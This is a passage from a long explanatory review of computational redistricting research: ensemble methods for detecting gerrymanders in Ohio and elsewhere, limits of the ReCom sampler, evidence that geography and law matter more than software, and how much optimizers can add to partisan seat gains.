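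The commission never stated how it weighed keeping cities whole against other goals, so the researchers inferred this from the maps. Every map in their first ensemble, which was built only on the minimum legal requirements, split at least ten cities and villages, while none of the official maps split more than eight. They took this as evidence that the mapmakers had tried to keep cities and villages whole, and added a penalty for residents left outside the district that held most of their community. They then made an ensemble to match the 2025 map, another to match the 2021 and 2022 maps, and a third that split fewer communities than any of those maps. Each of the four ensembles had 20,000 maps from four independent runs, and the runs agreed closely.

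The comparison uses precinct votes from 31 statewide contests between 2016 and 2026. It also measures partisan symmetry, meaning that each party would win the same number of seats with the same share of the vote. It assumes a uniform swing and compares the parties at vote shares from 50 to 55 percent. The table compares the official maps with the ensemble matched to the 2025 map.

| Measure | 2021 map | 2022 map | 2025 map | Ensemble |
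|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats with the 2018 votes for governor (47.9 percent Democratic) | 4 | 5 | 3 | Typically 5 to 8, most often 7 |
| Democratic seats with the 2026 votes for U.S. senator (52.6 percent Democratic) | 8 | 8 | 8 | Most often 8 |
| Ensemble maps less symmetric than the official map, out of 20,000 | 383 | 16 | 4 | – |

The district votes show how the maps did this. In all three maps, the two most Democratic districts were more Democratic than in 90 to 95 percent of the ensemble, depending on the election, which suggests that Democratic voters were packed into them. The next three districts had unusually many Republican voters, enough to outvote the remaining Democrats. On that measure, the 2025 map was more extreme than 99 percent of the ensemble in every election before 2026.

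The advantage disappeared when Democrats did well enough. With the 2026 votes for governor, which were 54.2 percent Democratic, the 2025 map gives Democrats ten seats, one more than the most common result in the ensemble. Herschlag and colleagues therefore describe the map as a firewall that a large swing can overcome, and reject the idea that the 2026 result proves it fair. The seat counts support this reading of the 2025 map. The case against the 2022 map depends more on symmetry and on where the voters are, since the five seats it produced in the 2018 comparison were within the ensemble's usual range.

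They checked two other explanations. Keeping more communities whole didn't remove the tilt, so Ohio's concern for its cities can't explain it. They then looked at 104 maps the public had submitted to the commission. Some were extreme, including one that would have given Republicans all 15 seats with the 2020 presidential votes and Democrats all 15 with the 2026 votes for governor. But the typical public map was close to the ensemble, even though most public maps were less compact.

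The 2026 precinct figures are partly estimates, because only 55 counties had published official precinct results when the team finished collecting them. This matters little for the main finding, which also appears in the earlier elections. The larger uncertainty comes from inferring the commission's policy from maps the team suspected were gerrymanders. If the commission split a city for partisan reasons, comparing its map with an ensemble that splits as many cities counts that choice as neutral, and would probably make the map look more ordinary than it is. The team used AI tools, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for much of the detailed computing, so people who audit maps can use advanced AI as well as people who draw them.

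### The analyst's choices

Tapp and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as 'the ensemble'" for a state, because analysts can choose among several programs and settings. To see how much these choices matter, they made 315 ensembles, 15 for each of three legislative bodies in each of seven states. They varied how ReCom picks districts to merge, how it draws trees, how strongly it avoids splitting counties and how close to equal the district populations must be.

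Changing the population limit made almost no difference. A stronger preference for whole counties helped Democrats in some places and hurt them in others, but it changed their average number of seats by at most 0.74, which was in North Carolina's 120-seat state House. The number of closely divided districts changed more, by almost three in Wisconsin's 99-seat Assembly.

An advantage of several seats is therefore unlikely to come from these settings alone. With the 2018 votes for governor, Ohio's 2025 map was four seats below the most common result in its ensemble. A party accused of gaining a single seat could more plausibly blame the analyst's choices. These tests also covered only one family of programs. Herschlag and colleagues found that stronger protection for Ohio's cities barely changed the partisan results, but they note that in an earlier expert report, Mattingly had seen such a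 change alter ensembles' partisan results.

The preference for compact districts raises a similar problem. McWhorter and DeFord (2025), in *The Marked Edge Walk*, compared Texas's enacted congressional map with one sampled by a method that chooses each map with probability proportional to its number of spanning trees. The method was about 10<sup>466</sup> times more likely to choose the sampled map than the enacted one. A legislature could fairly object to being compared with maps so much more compact than any it would draw. Giving every map equal probability would not solve the problem, because most of the sampled maps would then have winding districts.

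Newer samplers partly answer the objection by letting the analyst reduce the influence of spanning trees. In Ohio, the ensembles were about as compact as the official maps on two common measures, but they still gave extra weight to maps with many spanning trees, which Herschlag and colleagues acknowledge was probably not a goal of the commission. If a state says an analyst left out a legitimate aim, the analyst can add it and rerun the program, but only if the state can define the aim clearly enough to put into code.

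### Whether the program has run long enough

Even with the right rules, a program that stops too soon can give misleading results. Analysts usually check for this by starting it from several different maps and comparing the results. Tapp and colleagues ran ReCom for 50 million steps from each of five starting maps and saved one map in every 2,500. On every score, the share of maps below any given value differed by less than 2.6 percentage points between runs. Reversible ReCom did worse, and in some states even a billion steps gave too few independent maps. Agreement between runs is good evidence that the program ran long enough, but every run could still miss the same part of the range of possible maps.

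In June 2026, Gold proved in *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* that the program can get stuck. Gold constructed maps that divide a square grid into three connected districts of nearly equal size. Two of the districts don't touch, so the program can only merge the third district with one or the other. Either merger produces two large blocks joined by a corridor two squares wide, with another block attached to the middle of the corridor by a single square.

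No block is large enough to make up half of the merged area, even with the whole corridor added. To divide the area equally, the program has to cut through one of the end blocks and extend both parts along the corridor, one in each lane. A tree with at least two links across each half of the corridor makes this impossible, and nearly all random trees have them. If each half of the corridor is m squares long, the chance that a step changes the map is at most

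(4/3) × (8/9)<sup>m/2</sup>

with m/2 rounded down. For m = 200 that is about one in 100,000, and for m = 400 about one in 13 billion.

DeFord, Duchin and Solomon conjectured in 2019 that ReCom would need only a moderate number of steps on square grids. Gold's proof rules this out for Reversible ReCom, which keeps the old map whenever a tree can't be split evenly. The original ReCom keeps drawing trees until one can be, so the same delay would occur within a single step. A rule requiring compact districts would not exclude all such maps either, since Gold's are moderately compact.

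The practical danger is probably smaller. Gold leaves open how likely a program is to reach one of these maps from an ordinary start, and an analyst would notice a run that never moved. In *Census Dual Graphs*, Anderson, Cannon and colleagues (2026) drew random trees on networks of real census areas from almost every state. The chance that a tree would split into two equal parts fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of areas. Doubling n therefore about halves the chance, whereas doubling the length of Gold's corridor roughly squares the chance there, which makes a small chance far smaller. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because they tested whole states and treated every area as having the same population, while ReCom works on pairs of districts. They also note that nobody has proved how quickly ReCom gives representative maps of real places.

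Other samplers avoid this problem. Gold's example is the Balanced Up-Down Walk, which wouldn't have to rediscover the narrow path through the corridor. The √(2ε) test is more exposed to it because it must start at the enacted map. If that map were one of Gold's and the analyst used Reversible ReCom, nearly every step would repeat the same score, so the map would look ordinary and the test's failure would protect whoever drew it.

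## The view that geography, voters and law matter more than software

Some political scientists argue that the result of redistricting depends mostly on who draws the map, what the law forbids and where voters live, and that faster software changes it only a little. People who draw maps with optimizers and people who test maps with samplers both think software matters more than that. The skeptics disagree among themselves, and several also work on exposing gerrymanders. Jowei Chen and Kosuke Imai have been expert witnesses in redistricting cases and have also produced some of the best evidence for the importance of geography.

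### Gerrymanders before and after mapping software

The word "gerrymander" dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts signed a map with a long, twisting state senate district. Engstrom concludes in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Construction of American Democracy* that partisan maps have shaped states' delegations throughout American history and occasionally decided which party controlled the House.

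By the early 2000s many observers thought that computers had made gerrymandering much worse. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in *Vieth v. Jubelirer*, a 2004 case about Pennsylvania's congressional map, that parties could now spread their voters over as many districts as possible "with little risk of cutting their margins too thin." Altman, Mac Donald and McDonald tested this idea in *Pushbutton Gerrymanders* by asking state redistricting authorities what computers and data they had used in 1991 and 2001. They found that all but four states had used computers in 1991, slightly fewer states than the ACE Project reported.

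Too few states still drew maps by hand for the study to compare maps made with and without computers. Instead, it compared states that used different data and software features on how compact their congressional districts were and how many were competitive. A district counted as competitive if each party had between 45 and 55 percent of its presidential vote, after adjusting for the national result.

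In states that worked with census blocks, an average of 36 percent of districts were competitive, compared with 24 percent in states that worked with larger areas. If finer data made gerrymanders worse, the census-block states should have had fewer competitive districts. Their districts were also slightly more compact. States that used past votes had about as many competitive districts as states that didn't, although only seven maps were drawn without past votes.

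Altman and colleagues suggest that mapmakers who build districts from large geographic units can't adjust a district precisely, so they leave a bigger margin. This explanation is less reassuring than the numbers, because a party that can safely accept thinner margins can win more seats with the same votes. Breyer feared this outcome.

The argument from timing is stronger. House elections had already become less responsive to changes in the vote by the 1980s, when few states used computers for redistricting. The number of close House races rose after the 1991 redraw, when nearly every state had computers, and fell after the 2001 redraw, when the software did much the same things as it had in 1991. However, the number of competitive districts fell during the 1990s, which does fit the arrival of computers.

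These findings are about drawing tools, because no state had an optimizer that worked well. About half the states had software with an automatic drawing feature in 2001, but no commercial package could handle more than one goal at a time. The Texas Legislative Council had built a program that could, but it did poorly on a statewide map. By 2020, the Science article *Human-centered redistricting automation in the age of AI* could describe algorithms that explored trillions of maps on supercomputers without human intervention.

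### Where Democrats live

Democrats can lose several seats when mapmakers pack the party's city voters by accident. Chen and Rodden (2013), in *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, studied this effect in Florida, where the 2000 presidential vote was almost tied. Two years later, the state's Republican legislature adopted a congressional map on which George W. Bush had received more votes than Al Gore in 17 of the 25 districts, or 68 percent.

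They wrote a program to draw Florida districts without regard to party or race. It started with each of the state's 6,045 precincts as its own district, merged a randomly chosen district with its nearest neighbor, and repeated this until 25 districts remained. It then moved precincts across district lines until all district populations were within 5 percent of equal. Across 25 maps made this way, Bush won an average of 61 percent of the districts, with a range of 56 to 68 percent. The result did not depend on compactness. When the program merged neighbors without regard to distance, Bush won at least 14 of the 25 districts on all 250 maps.

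In Florida in 2000, geography both packed and cracked Democratic voters. Gore won more than 80 percent of the vote in almost 800 precincts, and Bush did so in only 80. Gore's strongest precincts were also next to one another, in Miami and other cities, so compact districts there held far more Democrats than the party needed to win. The college towns of Gainesville and Tallahassee were too small to fill a district, and voters in the more Republican countryside around them often outvoted their Democrats.

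An even split would have given Bush 12.5 districts. The average simulated map gave him about 15.3, so geography accounts for nearly three of the 4.5 extra districts he carried on the real map. Partisan line-drawing, chance or the Voting Rights Act, which the simulations did not account for, could explain the rest. Chen and Rodden could not show that the map was a deliberate gerrymander, because it was within the range of their simulations. Their method also does not guarantee that its maps are representative of all legal ones, a problem that later sampling methods are designed to address.

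They repeated the exercise in other states, shifting each state's vote to a tie. In about half of the states they could simulate, neutral maps gave Republicans an advantage of more than 5 percent of legislative seats. Democrats faced a smaller disadvantage in the South and West. The simulations slightly favored them in New Jersey, where they are spread evenly along an urban corridor. In Georgia, even an aggressive Democratic gerrymander could not fully overcome the disadvantage created by where the party's voters live. A reform that requires only compact, connected districts could therefore preserve a Republican advantage in states like Florida.

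Some commentators used the Florida results to argue that Republicans had not gerrymandered after 2010. Michael McDonald, one of the three who had doubted the effect of computers, disputed this in a HuffPost article, *Geography Does Not Necessarily Lead to Pro-Republican Gerrymandering*. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Chen and Rodden later found that geography had affected the national result more than partisan redistricting had, but they also found signs of successful gerrymanders in individual states.

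### Why incumbents keep winning

House incumbents who run again win almost 95 percent of the time, much more often than in the mid-twentieth century. Many commentators blame gerrymandering. Good Authority's *Does Gerrymandering Protect House Incumbents* (2009) summarized a paper in which John Friedman and Richard Holden tested that explanation.

Friedman and Holden used a method called regression discontinuity, which relies on the fact that a redraw changes districts all at once, while campaign money, media coverage and political polarization change gradually. If mapmakers protect incumbents, reelection rates should jump at each redraw, on top of any gradual trend. Friedman and Holden found instead that, other things equal, changes in redistricting had lowered incumbents' chances of reelection over time. They thought tighter legal limits on mapmakers, such as the Voting Rights Act, were a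 likely reason.

The raw figures also show no jump. Outside the Beltway's *The Gerrymandering Myth* quotes them from the pair's own account. Fewer than 2 percent of incumbents lost in 2002, just after a redraw, but the rate was as low in 1998, 2000 and 2004. More than twice as many lost in each election from 1992 to 1996, when the previous maps were new.

A new map also gives incumbents voters who don't know them yet. Born (2025) gives the example of Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican whose vote share fell in 2012, even though his new district was 2.2 points more Republican, and had nearly recovered by 2014. A drop just after a redraw can therefore hide some of the protection a map gives in later years.

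The larger limitation is that reelection rates measure how safe members are, and a party may sacrifice that safety to win more seats, as Wisconsin's Republicans did in 2011. Friedman and Holden themselves warned that gerrymandering had badly hurt the minority party in several states. Florida, Pennsylvania and Ohio had split evenly in the presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, yet together sent 42 Republicans and 20 Democrats to the House. Geography would also explain part of that gap.

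A national average can also hide states where mapmakers did protect incumbents. After the 2000 census, California's parties agreed on a map that kept every incumbent's seat safe, and only one of the state's 53 districts switched parties over the next decade, according to Campaigns & Elections.

Elsewhere, voters overcame the maps of that period. In *The United States House of Unrepresentatives*, Hirsch estimated that the new districts gave Republicans a head start of roughly 50 seats, and warned that Democrats might not regain the House that decade even if opinion moved heavily their way. Democrats regained it in 2006. The pollster Andrew Kohut, quoted in *Political Gerrymandering 2000–2008* (2009), said the Democratic wave had been strong enough to overcome safe-seat redistricting.

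### Gains that cancel out across the country

Justice Kagan predicted in 2018 that improving technology would make the gerrymanders of the 2020 cycle worse than those of 2010. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, studied the House maps adopted after the 2020 census. They compared the map in each of the 44 states with more than one district with 5,000 simulated maps that followed the state's own rules. They used the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes to estimate how many seats each party would win under each map, averaging over swings of the size seen in past elections.

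In 20 of the 44 states, the enacted map differed from the ensemble of neutral maps by more than chance would explain. Tilted maps gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats and Democrats 6.2, for a net Republican gain of about 2.3 (the figures are rounded). About two of the extra Republican seats came from Texas, and slightly less than two of the Democratic ones came from Illinois. Democrats needed 51.1 percent of the national vote to win half the House, but they would have needed 50.9 percent even under the neutral maps.

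Gerrymandering had a clearer effect on competition. There were 34 districts within 5 points of even, compared with 50 in the ensemble of neutral maps. Each additional percentage point of the national vote gained a party 7.8 seats, rather than the 9.2 it would have gained under neutral maps. At those rates, a party that gained three points nationally would pick up about 23 seats instead of 28.

Jasny, Kenny and colleagues applied the same method to the previous decade's maps in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025). The table assumes a tied national vote.

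| Measure | Maps after the 2010 census | Maps after the 2020 census |
|---|---|---|
| Republican advantage from geography, in seats | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| Total Republican advantage, in seats | About 16 | About 10 |
| States with a detectable tilt | 8 Republican, 3 Democratic | 8 Republican, 7 Democratic |
| Close districts under neutral maps | 67 | 50 |
| Close districts under enacted maps | 47 | 34 |

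Kagan was right that more states would have tilted maps, but the Republicans' net gain from line-drawing shrank because more of those maps favored Democrats than before. Most of the loss of close districts between the two decades came from geography, as rural areas became more Republican and cities more Democratic.

Actual House elections show little decline in competition. About 14 percent of races from 2012 to 2020 ended within 5 points, close to the average for the previous half century, according to the Center for Politics. King, Ebanks and Katz (2024) found no trend in the probability that a House winner would lose the next race. Individual candidates and national swings can make a race close even in a district that leans toward one party. These results don't rule out harm from the maps, since more races might have been close without gerrymandering.

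The cancellation also depended on who drew the maps in 2021 and 2022. Some of the maps that favored Democrats, including those in North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Michigan, came from courts or commissions. North Carolina's Republican legislature has since replaced its court-drawn map. The method takes each state's rules as given, so it would miss any advantage the rules create.

### Who holds the pen

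The skeptics conclude that a better optimizer would change little. A party can't use one where it doesn't control redistricting, can't lawfully adopt every map it finds, and can't change where its voters live. Controlling a state's government doesn't always let a party gerrymander. *Drawing the Lines* counts 23 states where a single party controlled the whole state government after the 2000 election, but that party could have gerrymandered the congressional map in only 13 of them. Some of the others had only one House seat.

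Party control of redistricting matters a good deal. Grossmann interviewed Daniel Kolliner and Eric McGhee in *Will partisan redistricting tip Congress*. Kolliner had linked Republican control of redistricting to large gains in seats, but found Democratic gains only in large states. McGhee had found that parties gained little from earlier mid-decade redraws.

Critics of this conclusion reply that voters within a state aren't helped when the two parties' gerrymanders cancel out nationally. An extra Democrat from Illinois doesn't represent Democrats in Houston, and they can't vote that member out at the next election. A House that responds less to votes is also entrenched in the ordinary sense, even if both parties benefit equally, because fewer members lose their seats when voters change their minds.

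The limits that skeptics rely on can also change. The *Rucho* decision weakened the legal limits, and a party can win control of a state it didn't hold before. Mapmakers can also offset changes in geography. Jasny and colleagues found that Texas's political geography had shifted toward Democrats more than any other state's by 2020, and that its Republican legislature responded with a map worth about two more seats to its own party. They found that new maps across the country tended to protect the existing balance from such shifts. All these figures measure what mapmakers chose to do, which may be well short of the all-out gerrymandering that researchers tried to estimate in 2026.

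## How many more seats a stronger optimizer can extract

A better optimizer helps a party only if there are maps that favor the party more than the ones its mapmakers already find, and if the law lets the party adopt them. Nobody can check every possible map to find out whether such maps exist, because there are far too many.

A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve. Navigation software finds the shortest route between two cities without trying every route, because it can rule out most of them at once. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for district maps, so a party that finds a very good map can't tell whether it has missed a better one. *Fairmandering* (Gurnee and Shmoys, 2021) points out that finding the best map is NP-hard for any useful goal. A fast method guaranteed to find the best map in every case would also solve thousands of other problems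 for which nobody has found a fast method. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find the best map for Texas, or how close an ordinary search comes to it.

### Search methods

Hill climbing gets stuck at the first map that no single change improves. Simulated annealing gets past some of these dead ends by accepting changes for the worse, often at first and rarely later. If a change would worsen the score by Δ, the program makes it with probability

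e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>

where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At a high temperature the program wanders almost freely, and near zero it is hill climbing. Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*, applied the method to Ireland, where an independent commission draws the constituencies by hand. Their score adds up penalties for unequal representation, long boundaries, disconnected pieces and crossing county lines, each multiplied by a weight. In County Cork, the program improved on the official constituencies in equality and compactness under a range of weights. A party could use the same program with a penalty for every seat it loses.

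*Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts* (Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues, 2020) proposed short bursts, a method that needs no temperature parameter. The program takes about ten ReCom steps without regard to the score, then starts again from the best map found along the way. Within a burst, it can pass through worse maps to reach a better one.

Researchers compared three search methods on the Louisiana House, which has 105 districts, by looking for maps with as many majority-Black districts as possible. Ordinary ReCom runs found at most 18 to 21 such districts. Biased runs, which usually rejected any step that lowered the count, did better but on average still fell short of the 28 in the enacted map. Short bursts found as many as 33. With the same 100,000 steps per run, the choice of method made a large difference. The programs worked under a slightly stricter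 population limit than the people who drew the enacted map.

Gurnee and Shmoys first build a large stock of districts, then choose among them. Their program splits a state into a few regions and keeps splitting them until each piece is one district, trying several splits at every stage. Districts from different regions always fit together, so relatively few districts can produce an enormous number of maps. For example, a program that divides a 16-district state into eight two-district regions, then splits each region in 32 different ways, draws only 512 districts. These combine into 32<sup>8</sup> maps, or about a trillion. Those maps would all share the same eight regions, so in practice the program repeats the process from hundreds or thousands of different first splits.

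The second stage is an integer program, a set of yes-or-no choices under exact constraints. It picks districts from the stock so that every area belongs to exactly one. For a goal that adds up across districts, such as expected seats, a quicker method works upward from single districts. It gives each region the highest total that any of its sampled splits can reach, using the best score for each part. This finds the best map in the whole collection, though a better one may exist outside it.

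With this method, Gurnee and Shmoys found that even with reasonably compact districts, Democrats' expected share of the U.S. House could range from 43 to 62 percent, a difference of roughly 80 seats. Reaching either end of that range would require maps that favor the same party in every state. The range therefore shows how much district lines can matter, and it is far larger than what either party could gain from better software. The potential shift also varies by state, from up to half of the seats in Colorado to very few in Iowa or West Virginia.

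They also compared their program with ReCom in a sample of states, giving each method the same number of districts. Their program found a wider range of outcomes in every state but Nebraska. The most extreme map in an ordinary ensemble therefore tends to understate how extreme a gerrymander could be.

### Which voters to put together

Optimizers could also help by finding a better strategy than packing and cracking. If a mapmaker knew exactly how everyone would vote, packing and cracking would already be the best strategy. A party with 40 percent of the vote would fill 20 percent of the districts entirely with opponents and win the other 80 percent by the narrowest possible margin. In general, a party with a share m of the vote, where m is less than half, could win a share 2m of the seats.

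Real mapmakers have only estimates of how people will vote, and opinion shifts after the map is drawn. Friedman and Holden (2007) prove in *Optimal Gerrymandering* that under these conditions, given some assumptions about the data, a party should group its strongest supporters together rather than spread them evenly. The median voter decides each district, so a devoted supporter adds no more than a lukewarm one when both are already on the winning side of the median. If the data are precise enough, the party should also put its fiercest opponents in the same district as its most devoted supporters, who outvote them with a slightly larger block. It should then fill the remaining districts the same way, with less and less extreme voters.

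In their main numerical example, an evenly divided state has five districts. The party drawing the map fills its safest district with 62 percent of voters from the friendly end of the range and 38 percent from the hostile end, and wins it 87.5 percent of the time. The party expects to win 2.8 seats, compared with 2.5 without gerrymandering. With much poorer data, it expects 2.54. They also prove that more precise data always helps the mapmaker.

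*The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that this pattern depends on whether mapmakers are more uncertain about the swing across a whole district or about how individual voters will choose. Matching extremes is best when they can predict individuals much better than swings. But in precinct results from the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections, uncertainty about individuals made up about 98.6 percent of the total, measured as variance, and at least 96 percent in every state with an estimate. Most precincts split much closer to 50–50 than to 100–0, so a mapmaker who knows a voter's precinct still knows little about that person's vote.

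In these conditions, the best plan is close to traditional packing and cracking. A party with less than about 54 percent of the vote does best by isolating its most hostile precincts and pairing the strongest of the rest with the weakest, aiming for about 54 percent in each district it means to win. A more popular party does best by making all its districts alike. The exact optimum is more complicated, but in a closely divided state it adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the party's expected share of seats compared with simple packing and cracking. The largest gain in any state is 0.56 points, in Rhode Island.

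A cleverer strategy therefore gains mapmakers almost nothing. They can gain more by fitting the usual strategy to a real state, where districts have to be connected, because the model lets them combine precincts from anywhere. Better data could matter too. Kolotilin and Wolitzky say they would have to redo their analysis if mapmakers could split precincts finely enough to isolate very small groups of voters, but they know of no evidence that this is widespread.

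Their estimates also suggest how good the best human mapmakers already are. With an expected 52.6 percent of the vote and no geographic limits, a Republican mapmaker in North Carolina could win an average of 74 percent of the seats. Under Thomas Hofeller's 2016 map, Republicans won 77 percent with almost the same share of the vote. A single election can differ from the average, but it seems an optimizer could not have won Republicans many more seats than Hofeller did.

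### All-out gerrymandering in every state

*Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* (Kenny, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much further the parties could take redistricting. Finished in June 2026, two months after *Callais* weakened the Voting Rights Act, it considers two scenarios.

In the first scenario, every state draws nonpartisan maps and ignores race. These maps had 1.9 fewer minority-opportunity districts than nonpartisan maps that followed the earlier reading of the Act. Such districts, where minorities make up more than 35 percent of adults, usually elect Democrats, and Republicans gained an expected 1.1 seats. The changes are small because many minority voters live close together, and ordinary compactness rules tend to keep their communities whole.

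In the second scenario, all-out gerrymandering, the party in control of each state draws as many safe seats for itself as it can. A seat is safe if the party won at least 53 percent of its two-party presidential vote in 2024. In states with a divided legislature, the governor's party draws the map. The researchers ran short bursts more than two dozen times per state so that the search wouldn't keep settling on similar maps. They also included several hand-drawn gerrymanders published online. They used AI models only to help with supporting code, Claude Opus 4.8 for the simulation code and GPT-5.5 for the chart code.

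The table gives their counts of House districts, based on 2024 presidential votes. The 2026 column uses the maps in place in mid-June, before Missouri went back to its old map. The last column leaves out optimized maps for Arizona, Colorado, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington, where a party would face large institutional barriers.

| Districts | 2024 maps | 2026 maps | All states optimized | Optimized, without the six states |
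|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican majority | 230 | 236 | 226 | 239 |
| Democratic majority | 205 | 199 | 209 | 196 |
| Leading party has 50–53 percent | 57 | 47 | 22 | 29 |
| Leading party has 53–63 percent | 190 | 221 | 283 | 267 |
| Leading party has over 63 percent | 188 | 167 | 130 | 139 |
| Competitive (45–55 percent Democratic) | 91 | 75 | 59 | 67 |
| Democratic majority and over 35 percent minority adults | 146 | 140 | 137 | 129 |

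The optimized maps have fewer landslide districts and fewer near-ties than the enacted ones. They have many more districts that one party wins comfortably without wasting many votes.

The parties' gains mostly cancel out. If every state gerrymanders as much as it can, Republicans have a majority in ten fewer districts than under the 2026 maps and four fewer than under the 2024 maps. Kenny and colleagues still estimate a slight national advantage for Republicans, though the estimate is very uncertain and the advantage is smaller than under race-blind nonpartisan maps. Without the six states, Republicans have 13 more districts than when every state gerrymanders fully. The search program is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from law and political control.

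Competition and minority representation would suffer even if the parties came out nearly even. Kenny and colleagues estimate 24.0 fewer competitive seats on average but don't specify the baseline. In the table, the number falls by 32 from the 2024 maps and by 16 from the 2026 maps. They also estimate a loss of 13.1 minority-opportunity districts, apparently compared with race-blind nonpartisan maps, and a loss of 15.0, or about half, from existing levels. The simpler count in the table's last row falls by only nine from the 2024 maps, so the estimated loss depends heavily on the definition.

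Kenny and colleagues present the optimized maps as opportunities and don't predict that states will adopt them. Legislatures might hold back because of lawsuits, public opposition or their own incumbents. They might also go further and accept margins thinner than the 53 percent standard allows. A district that looks open to a minority group's candidate might not elect one, for example if that candidate loses the primary. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the most seats available.

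The larger difficulty in using the study to judge software is that it compares maps drawn for different purposes and under different legal limits, rather than maps drawn by stronger and weaker optimizers. Its figures therefore combine the effects of a party's goals, the legal limits on it, and its ability to find maps that serve those goals. The enacted maps give some idea of that ability. Redraws between 2024 and mid-2026 had already removed 16 competitive districts, half of the 32 that would disappear if every state optimized. Mapmakers in about ten states did this without any known advance in search methods.

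### Neutral rules as a brake

Rules about compactness and county lines would constrain an optimizer if a map favoring one party had to break them. Judges often assume that goals like these conflict. In *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (2026), the Harvard law professor Stephanopoulos tested that assumption with more than 14 billion maps generated by the ReCom algorithm, covering Congress and both legislative chambers in seven states. He scored a sample of the maps on compactness, county splitting, partisan fairness, competitiveness and minority representation, then measured how strongly the scores were correlated.

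Of the 143 correlations, 105 were weaker than 0.1 and only nine were stronger than 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Maps from a different sampler, covering 44 states, gave similar results, with somewhat stronger relationships in states with few districts. Some North Carolina maps scored in the top quarter on compactness, respect for county lines and competitiveness, and in the top tenth on partisan fairness and minority representation.

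Stephanopoulos also offers an explanation for why judges see conflicts between redistricting goals. He took the congressional map that court-appointed experts drew for North Carolina in 2022 and altered it in 100 separate runs of 100 ReCom steps each. On average, the altered maps were less compact and split more counties. The conflict between goals faded as the program moved further from the original map and found maps that beat it. Someone who imagines small changes to one good map will therefore see tradeoffs that mostly disappear across the full range of maps. Conflicts become unavoidable at some point, but enacted maps are usually far from that point.

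This weakens a state's excuse that its map is tilted because the districts had to be compact. It also makes compactness a weak restraint, because if a fair map can usually be drawn without making districts less compact, a tilted one usually can too. Stephanopoulos notes that an algorithm makes it much easier to draw a "stealth" gerrymander that follows the traditional rules. Gurnee and Shmoys's results support this, since their 80-seat range came entirely from compact districts. A program can keep searching until it finds a compact map that also gains a seat, while a person drawing by hand may have to choose between the two.

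Correlations among ordinary maps can't show what happens at the extremes, however, where an optimizer searches. A strict rule can still reduce the mapmaker's seats there. Kolotilin and Wolitzky estimate that keeping every county whole would lower a Republican mapmaker's expected share of seats from 75.4 to 70.9 percent, averaged across states. The loss is close to zero in strongly Republican states, where the best plan is to make all districts alike and whole counties serve nearly as well as precincts. The true loss is probably larger than the estimate, because the model ignores how few counties some states have. But most actual rules allow some county splits, which would make the loss smaller.

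### Where there is still room

Democrats could gain the most additional seats in Illinois, New York and California, according to Kenny and colleagues. New York would first have to bypass its redistricting commission, as California did in 2025 with voters' approval. In Illinois, the obstacle may be the party's reluctance to break up districts that now elect minority voters' preferred candidates. Democrats also have considerable room to gain seats in Colorado in theory, but it is one of the six states with large institutional barriers.

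Republicans' remaining opportunities to gain seats are mainly in the South. In Mississippi, an optimized map would probably produce four safe Republican seats out of four, although minorities would make up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the adults in each district. Republicans have less to gain in Texas and North Carolina, where legislatures have already moved Republican voters out of safe districts to create more Republican-leaning ones. They can gain nothing more in Tennessee, where all nine districts now lean heavily Republican. A party may also decline to take seats it could probably get, as in Indiana and South Carolina.

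In most of these states, law or political choice limits the party's seats before the search does. Congressional maps are also fairly small problems, and Tennessee's has only nine districts. A stronger optimizer would probably help more in a state legislature with a hundred or more districts. In the 105-seat Louisiana House, short bursts found up to six more majority-Black districts than biased runs of the same length, using the same data and rules.

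## Whether an optimized advantage survives a change in the vote

Once a party's mapmakers have packed and cracked opposing voters, they can usually gain another seat only by making the party's existing seats less safe.

Suppose a party averages 52 percent of the vote across ten districts of equal size. Its mapmakers can draw a cautious map with eight winnable districts or an aggressive one with nine. The third map in the table is not designed to favor either party, and the party's vote share rises by 3 points from each district to the next.

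| | Cautious map | Aggressive map | Evenly spaced map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party's vote share | 57% in eight districts, 32% in two | 54.5% in nine districts, 29.5% in one | From 38.5% to 65.5% |
| Seats with no swing | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Seats after a 5-point swing against it | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Seats after an 8-point swing against it | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expected seats | 7.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Chance of winning at least six seats | 96% | 87% | 55% |

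The last two rows assume a uniform swing, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points. A district at 57 percent is 7 points, or 1.75 standard deviations, from defeat, so the party holds it 96 percent of the time. A district at 54.5 percent is 1.125 standard deviations away, so the party holds it 87 percent of the time. Multiplying these chances by eight and nine districts, respectively, gives the expected seats.

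The aggressive map wins about 0.15 more seats on average than the cautious one, but it raises the risk of losing the majority from 4 percent to 13 percent. An optimizer set to maximize expected seats would choose the aggressive map, while one set to keep control would choose the cautious map. Most of the 13 percent risk exists because votes in the districts shift together. If the nine districts each had an independent 13 percent chance of defeat, the party would lose its majority only about 2 percent of the time.

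The results also depend on the user's assumptions. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the two maps have almost the same expected seats. If the data overstate the party's support by 3 points, the expected seats fall to 6.7 on the cautious map and 5.8 on the aggressive one, and the chances of a majority fall to 84 and 65 percent.

A dummymander is a gerrymander that loses seats for the party it was meant to help because it spreads that party's voters too thinly. Whether a map is a dummymander depends on the election and on the map it replaced. Under the aggressive map, the party still wins all nine seats after a 3-point swing, but after a 5-point swing the map looks like a dummymander compared with either of the others.

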